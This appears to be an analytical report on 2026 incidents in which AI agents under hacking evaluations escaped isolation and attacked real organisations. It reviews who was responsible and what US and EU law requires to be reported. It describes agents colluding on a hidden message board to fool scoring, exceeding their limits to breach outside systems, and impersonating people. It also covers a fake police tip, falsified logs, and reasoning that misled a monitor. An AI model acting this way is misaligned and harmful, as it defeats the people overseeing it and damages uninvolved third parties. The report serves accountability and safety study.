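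If OpenAI had acted in May, it might have changed the model as well as the test environment. According to the technical report, the research model was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. The training also sometimes rewarded agents that got results by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which makes such probing more frequent. The control rods at Chernobyl did not become more dangerous while the designers forgot about them, but after missing the warning in May, OpenAI probably went on teaching the model some of the habits that later led to the breach.

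The alert on 27 June was more specific. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages through the internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI's account does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a hacking test produces signs of hacking even when it goes as planned, so an alert about it looks like a false alarm. If so, security alerts were a poor safeguard for this test unless someone had written down in advance what counted as an escape.

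OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But the responders had found the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Some of OpenAI's staff knew enough to argue against a restart, but the people who could have prevented it apparently did not.

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. Two days earlier, it had discovered that agents had taken administrator control of one of its services. It paused some evaluations, removed the credentials the agents had misused, blocked the route it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. Fixing one flaw was weak evidence that the test was safe, because the agents were good at finding flaws. OpenAI still restarted, launching tens of thousands of agents with refusals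 still reduced, the classifiers off and no monitor reading the agents' reasoning. The earliest runs that the outside investigators examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again about three hours later.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. This suggests that the rules in June were unclear, which weakens the case for blaming the on-call staff as prosecutors blamed Vasquez after the Tempe crash. Staff are now also expected to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it.

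### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

The agents, meanwhile, had turned to OpenAI's own network, where unusual activity set off a security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so.

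OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day and the public on 21 July, whether or not any law required it to. This was quick, but OpenAI took a little too much credit in saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", because Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack a week earlier.

The details followed more slowly. OpenAI first called the main model a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that it had never planned to release the model. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case. On 29 July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI presented a fuller account at the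 Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its technical report three weeks later.

### The causes in each account

The three main accounts of the breach cover different parts of it.

| Account | Main causes | What it leaves aside |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Weaknesses in how its servers processed uploaded data | Who ran the agents, which it did not yet know |
| OpenAI, 26 August | The models' behaviour, unknown software flaws, missing safeguards in internal tests and slow escalation | A continuing review of how it responds to such incidents |
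| METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | Impossible tasks, and agents that pooled their work to fool the scoring system | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's own response |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first account of the breach and mainly described the company's own weaknesses. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and said it had "fixed the root vulnerability". It also apologised to its users. The attack had unfolded over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

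These weaknesses were but-for causes of the breach, as Herzberg's decision to cross the road was of her death in Tempe. They matter for what Hugging Face owes its users, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI ran its test responsibly. OpenAI could not know how well any particular outside company would defend itself, so it had to contain the agents.

OpenAI's summary begins with four patterns in the models' behaviour: finding unintended ways to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It then covers the missing safeguards and the weak response to early warnings. This order may be reasonable for engineers who want to train a better model, but it is less useful as an account of responsibility, because the models cannot answer for their behaviour and OpenAI had trained them.

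The technical report also calls the incident an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is difficult to reconcile with the report's own timeline, in which agents built a message board and reached the internet in May, and took over an internal service in June. Landsberg's argument about the Tempe crash applies here too. Nobody could have predicted the date or the victim, but the kind of event was foreseeable by 5 July at the latest.

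OpenAI's technical report of 26 August states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary of the same date states that they "should have", which admits a fault. The summary also states that weaknesses in OpenAI's response to these signals contributed to the incident, which is the clearest acceptance of responsibility in either document.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. Hugging Face, in its later timeline, instead inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same reason in its first statement. About 1,200 agents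 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's scoring system did not make that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had told the agents that only one route to the flag was acceptable and that they would fail if they used another, but it did not enforce this rule. Uber had similarly banned drivers from using phones at the wheel but seldom checked. Like Uber's in-car cameras, the agents' chains of thought provided evidence of violations. The agents wrote openly about cheating, but no monitor was reading what they wrote.

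The test may also have measured less than OpenAI hoped. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. If that estimate is right and holds for the 898 tasks, at least 270 or so of them are impossible. OpenAI says its models had produced correct answers to all but 198, so they would have passed 70 or more without doing what the test was meant to measure. That possibility weakens the case for running the test at this scale with so few protections.

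### Whether the production safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the attack. The claim is partly a reassurance to customers, but if true, it also makes the decision to leave those safeguards off look worse.

OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is true but not very informative, because the tasks consist of hacking and the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that did exactly what OpenAI wanted. Hugging Face ran into the same limitation when it sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead. The METR and Redwood investigators also needed OpenAI to turn off its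 classifiers for them so that they could study the records.

The standing instructions are more promising. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym attack systems outside their task, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the agents have the instructions and software that customers use. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have been left. The real effect could have been larger, because agents drew one another in through the message board. The results are preliminary, however, and OpenAI does not say which model it used. It also does not say how much the instructions would have lowered the hacking scores, so it is unclear whether they were compatible with the test.

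OpenAI also tried its automatic reviewer on some of the runs from the incident, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. It could have blocked an action or required a person's approval before the agent carried it out, which makes it a stronger protection than an alert.

OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this claim is about the monitor it was using by late August, which it had improved with the incident in mind, and the older monitor might have done worse. Uber's simulation with its later software had the same weakness, since in both cases the developer already knew what the system had to detect. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the run had continued after a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June.

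Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these claims. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but their investigation did not cover this question.

### Whether isolation was an adequate replacement

The NTSB faulted Uber for turning off Volvo's automatic braking without replacing its full capabilities, and one can ask whether OpenAI fully replaced its refusals and classifiers. In normal use, they keep the model from helping to attack outsiders. Isolation can protect outsiders at least as well, because an isolated agent cannot reach them, whatever it attempts. Before May 2026, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that isolation was a full replacement.

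But the isolation depended on software, and OpenAI had set up the test to make the agents as good as possible at defeating software. It reduced their refusals, gave them extra computing power and let them work for days, which made the isolation more likely to fail. Uber relied on an operator whose attention weakened as the car improved. In both cases, the replacement safeguard became less reliable as the system under test became more capable.

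Isolation was also nearly the only safeguard that could stop an agent, because the security tools could only raise alerts. OpenAI's technical report now recommends several overlapping, independent controls and advises against assuming that any one of them is fully reliable.

By 7 July the argument for relying on isolation was no longer sound. Agents had got around it in May and again in June, and OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise on 5 July. A developer that replaces a safeguard needs to compare the two again when it learns that the replacement has failed. OpenAI would then have needed to add a safeguard, such as the monitors it already used elsewhere, or remove the agents' access to the service they had compromised. It blocked that access on 20 July, within a day or so of the second alert. Blocking it earlier would have made some tests harder to run, since agents need to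 install software, but it was clearly possible.

OpenAI's best defence is that the agents used previously unknown software flaws. This excuses it for not fixing those flaws, but it is a weaker excuse when the test was designed to measure how well agents find and exploit flaws. As in Uber's case, what mattered was which other safeguards protected the public, and OpenAI could cite few that were in place on 7 July.

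### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood could investigate only with OpenAI's consent. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked with them under a contract with METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to clarify how it had assembled the data and to provide more. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

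OpenAI set the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators saw came from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on 6 July, and no messages from the earlier message board. OpenAI says the rebuild wiped those messages, although it also says in its technical report that it preserved the old service's storage. OpenAI assured the investigators that they were not missing any critical steps.

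The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Those limits exclude almost everything that bears on OpenAI's responsibility. The warning in May and the discovery on 19 July fell outside the period the investigators covered. Their report briefly describes the security investigation on 5 July and the restart on 7 July, but relies largely on what OpenAI told them. It is therefore a good independent source on what the agents did and why, but OpenAI remains the main source on its staff's decisions.

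OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. For example, citing intellectual property, it limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

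The investigators were unusually open about this pressure. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They also thanked OpenAI for answering their questions and providing data, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Even honest investigators are in a difficult position when they need a company's goodwill to be invited again, a problem the NTSB does not have.

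The investigators also could not run the research model that was behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the test with the safeguards on, which would have been the most direct way to check OpenAI's claims about those safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs this kind of access.

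The amount of material also limited the investigation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They saw no sign that it had, but were not confident they would have noticed.

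Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. At least one online critic blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms of the outside inquiry and called for access like the NTSB's. OpenAI says that its board's safety committee oversaw the review. The company did bring in other outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it chose all the outsiders itself.

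### Whether anyone could face charges

On 3 August, Schneier, a computer security writer, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after a graduate student released it as an experiment.

The comparison with Robert Morris is weak on intent. A court convicted him because he meant his program to enter other people's computers, though he did not mean it to do so much damage. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to enter anyone's computers, and the main offences in the Act require intentional access. A prosecutor could call the restart on 7 July reckless, but recklessness about whether software will break in is not obviously enough for those offences.

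Hugging Face could in principle seek compensation in a civil court, where it would not have to prove a crime. So far the two companies have presented themselves as partners. In OpenAI's first statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams. If they settle any claim privately, as Uber and Herzberg's family did, no judge will have to decide whether OpenAI should have restarted the test.

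## Tests run with outside evaluators, and who answers for them, 2026

OpenAI built and ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, so no one else shared the blame for the set-up. But developers also hand tests to outside evaluators, and in 2026 several of those tests affected people and organisations that had no part in them. Responsibility was harder to settle in these cases because one organisation had made the model, another had built the test, and the two sometimes misunderstood each other about which protections were in place.

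The table covers tests involving three outside evaluators and, for comparison, tests that Anthropic ran by itself. Irregular is a company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Trajectory Labs is a small firm whose agents interfered with the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

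| Test | Who set it up | Missing safeguards | Who was watching | Who found the problem | Whom the published account holds responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models, from January | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic instructed the models | Classifiers and usual monitoring, by decision; isolation from the internet, by error | Nobody in real time | Anthropic, in a later review | Both companies and, since September, the models' behaviour |
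| Irregular's tests of Meta's and OpenAI's models | Irregular | Isolation from the internet, by error | The developers learned of the problem from Irregular | Irregular | A misconfiguration, which Meta attributes to Irregular |
| AISI's 122 runs, July | AISI | Classifiers and limits on internet access, by decision | AISI's general security monitoring | AISI's security team | AISI's own choices and the agents' behaviour |
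| Anthropic's tests on live websites, disclosed in October | Anthropic | Isolation from live websites, by decision | Nobody noticed at the time | Anthropic, in a later review | Mainly the models' persistence, which Anthropic promises to train away |
| Trajectory's test, October | Trajectory | Supervision and a working barrier to Epoch's live site, apparently by error | A manager who went on medical leave | Trajectory knew by the time it redirected the agents | Trajectory |

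### Three organisations that nobody meant to attack

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. It reported this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular had built all the exercises, in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls "a misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular.

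In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. In the last, an internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

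Irregular told Meta that one of Meta's models had reached the internet during a test and exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. OpenAI disclosed its own case involving Irregular on 4 August. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) adds that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Irregular described the incident as the "exact same evaluation" issue that other customers had reported.

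In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explained that its engineers had chosen a fictional company name that matched a little-known real web domain, and that their usual check had missed the match. It pointed out that the models' instructions included the addresses of the simulated target, that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, and that nobody had told the models in the other runs to attack the real domain. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape" and that it had no open issues.

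The open connection explains more than the matching name does. The matching name accounts for which company Opus 4.7 attacked, but Anthropic says that its three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, and the other two did not depend on a matching name. Mythos 5 could still have published its software with a better name check, whereas isolation would have stopped all three incidents.

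### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It thought the models had "arguably reasonably" believed they were in a simulation. In September O'Brien similarly argued in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (2026) that the summer's breakouts revealed flaws in evaluations, not rogue models.

By then Anthropic had partly changed its mind. In a longer assessment that month, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in another test built by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

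Anthropic gathered part of the evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with details changed. When it made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack it, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might well have prevented the Opus 4.7 breach, but it is less certain that it would have stopped Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic had drawn "cautious optimism" partly from the research model's decision to stop. The reruns suggest that the decision was luck, since the model continued its attack in most of them.

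This affects how the two companies share responsibility. If the models had behaved reasonably on false information, most of the fault would lie with whoever gave them the information and left the connection open. If they ignored good evidence that they were harming strangers, more of the fault lies with Anthropic, which trained them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a conclusion that makes its position worse. It has also agreed to let METR, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, investigate for at least eight weeks with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These are much better terms than the investigators had at OpenAI.

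### Control, knowledge and contract

Responsibility can be divided by who controlled each part of the set-up. Irregular controlled the network, so it is responsible for the open connection. Anthropic chose to run the models without classifiers or its usual monitoring, told them they were offline, and set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic acknowledges that running models this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks. If so, either the classifiers or the isolation would have prevented the attacks, and the absence of each was a but-for cause.

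Anthropic meant the isolation to replace the classifiers, but relied on another company to provide it and did not make sure it existed. Irregular built the environment on which everyone's safety depended, so it was more involved than Volvo had been in Uber's tests.

Checking the connection would have been far more effective than reading transcripts. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a breach, so a random one per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Either company could have tried to reach an outside website from the test machine before the first run, which would probably have revealed the problem at once.

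Responsibility can also be judged by what each party knew or should have known. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection until late July. But Anthropic had records of the January incident for about seven months, and in all four Opus 4.7 runs the model had written that its target was real. Uber likewise recorded its operators but seldom watched the recordings. Anthropic also knew its models better than Irregular did, and had previously published milder examples of the same recklessness. Irregular knew its own environment, and only it could see the same fault affecting several customers.

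What the parties knew matters more after the first disclosure. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, yet CyberScoop dates OpenAI's Irregular incident to 29 July. If the model ran on 29 July, and that is not just when someone identified the problem, Irregular was still using a faulty environment two days after a customer had warned it, which would be considerably harder to excuse than the original mistake.

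A developer and an evaluator can also divide responsibility by contract, for example by requiring the evaluator to check its network, report problems or cover the developer's losses. Such a contract mainly settles which of them bears the cost afterwards. The organisations that the models attacked had signed nothing, so a contract between Anthropic and Irregular could not stop them from making a claim against either company.

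SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that typical contracts for security tests list targets, exclusions and conditions for stopping, but assume that the environment works as both sides believe. It proposes that evaluators record the configuration of every run, so that a customer can find out months later whether a fault affected its tests. Such records would have helped Meta and OpenAI, which depended on Irregular to tell them whether their tests were affected. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards, and OpenAI said it would review its outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access.

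For the Irregular tests, control seems the best guide to responsibility, provided that it includes control over whether to run the test. Irregular apparently made the more basic error, but Anthropic made such an error dangerous by removing the other protections, and could have checked for one. Meta's first statement is less satisfactory because it blamed Irregular's misconfiguration without saying what Meta had done to verify the isolation, although Meta promised a full account later. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible attitude for an engineering team but not an admission of liability, and leaves open how much of the responsibility is Irregular's.

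### Internet access by decision

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' hacking classifiers switched off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

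Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

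AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had no monitoring designed for the test. Its security team noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring on 28 July, about three days after the trouble began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

Anthropic's model began to misbehave in AISI's test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking evaluations because it had found signs of a similar problem. In its July account, Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations but does not mention warning other evaluators. A warning might have led AISI to close the connection, though AISI already had the news from OpenAI.

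AISI's test also had an error. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Like the Hugging Face investigators, AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage such behaviour, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI describes its own choices frankly, but it is less convincing when it calls what the agents did "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", because the test was meant to measure hacking skill and the strangers the agents approached had not agreed to help. The developers also had some responsibility because they let AISI remove their classifiers. On 23 October, Anthropic published its review of how Mythos 5 had behaved. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found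 it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

An evaluator that reduces a safeguard on purpose at least knows what is missing and can add something else. AISI, for example, could have watched the runs as they happened. Nobody at Irregular or Anthropic could compensate for a connection they did not know was open, and that mistake also made the models' instructions false. So an evaluator should answer for what it put in place of a safeguard it chose to reduce, while after a mistake the question is who should have checked.

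### Real forms and a false tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases from tests it had run itself. It ran some of them on the live internet to learn how its models handled real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. Anthropic did not name the agency, but the State Department said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through its website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

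News reports disagree about when Anthropic's model submitted the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) puts all of them in 2026, with the 19 in August. If PJ Media is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice most of the applications. If HuffPost Greece is right, the model submitted them after Anthropic had started searching its transcripts for such behaviour.

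In another test, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which the site's filter marked as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to report it, so watching the test would have helped much more than faster notification.

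Responsibility is simpler here because Anthropic made the model, designed the tests and allowed the internet access. Anthropic says most of the behaviour came from models working around an obstacle when they should have stopped. That is probably true, but a practice form that fails to load is an ordinary fault, and Anthropic could have blocked submissions to the real site. It has now cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

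### Trajectory Labs and Epoch's standards

In an October test, Trajectory gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, according to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for benchmark answers that were not there, probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

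This was an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model behaves as well as what it can do, so the pressure on the agents may have been intentional. But AISI and the Hugging Face investigators had already connected impossible tasks with agents going out of bounds, and once the agents first left the copy, Trajectory also knew that its barrier did not work. In its own report, Trajectory admits failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Supervision of the test depended too heavily on one person, as it did in Uber's cars with a single operator.

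Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators:

- **Informed consent before a test.** Trajectory could have asked Epoch before sending agents to its site. Consent would have done little in the Irregular cases, because nobody intended to involve the companies that the models attacked.
- **Active monitoring during a test.** This would have helped in every case in the table, provided that the person or program watching could stop the run. The monitor also has to be hard to persuade. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated.
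- **Full reporting afterwards.** Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, has collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that fewer than a quarter fully disclosed the root cause, and that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

The standards do not settle who should pay when a test goes wrong, or whether the developer or the evaluator must monitor it. Anthropic and Irregular each left a gap that the other could have covered, so it would be safer to make both responsible for checking that the test is isolated and to name one person who can stop it.

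Neither Trajectory nor Epoch had to publish anything. Neely thinks that each was open because it knew the other would publish, and that this did more to set standards than any pending law. Neely may be right about these two organisations, but Epoch could publish its side only because it knew what had happened. The companies that Claude broke into depended on Anthropic to tell them.

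## What AI developers must report, and proposals to change it, 2024 to 2026

Several of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 found out only because a developer chose to tell them. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a reporting law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. But the three states defined a reportable incident so narrowly that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face arguably didn't qualify, and none of their reporting rules requires a developer to tell the victim.

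### The legal duties

The state laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
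- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

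The New York State Assembly (2026) used the same four categories in a bill to amend the state's RAISE Act, and the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The categories also appear in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted version as closely tracking the other two laws.

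In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail, and OpenAI has signed it.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Enforcement includes | Internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Covered, except for deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit |
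| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred; 24 hours in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same four | As in New York | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | As in California |
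| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Unclear for unreleased models |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, with a category for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | As in the act | Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act | Covers the model's whole life cycle |

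The fines in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The audits in Illinois may matter more, because the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer and has access to unredacted documents. However, the engrossed text requires the auditor to check the developer's compliance with the section on safety frameworks, not with the separate section on reporting incidents. An auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

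California, New York and Illinois require developers to report very little about an incident. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York and Illinois have almost the same form. None of the three states requires the developer to list the safeguards that were off.

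Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest the state laws come to routine reporting on unreleased models. But requiring developers to report their risk assessments gives them a reason to do fewer, or less thorough ones, unless the law sets a minimum. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) raises this problem.

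### How California narrowed its definition

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for instance because a model had acted on its own in ways no user had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Legislators amended SB 53, its successor, to meet opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), they limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* says that companies would now have to report hacking only if it caused physical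 harm.

New York's original bill required reports of incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, and it allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The 2026 amendment replaced these provisions with California's four categories and a maximum of $3 million. Three states now use the same definition, which benefits companies but leaves the same gap in all three.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

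The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in July 2026, but all three laws use the same definition, so one analysis covers them. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI analyzed the definition within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Later evidence strengthens the case on one point.

| Part of the definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, causing death or injury | The breach injured nobody | No |
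| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but the damage was nowhere near the thresholds | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | Agents left their test environment, but injured nobody | No |
| Deception: the model used deceptive techniques | Agents reportedly falsified parts of their activity logs | Probably |
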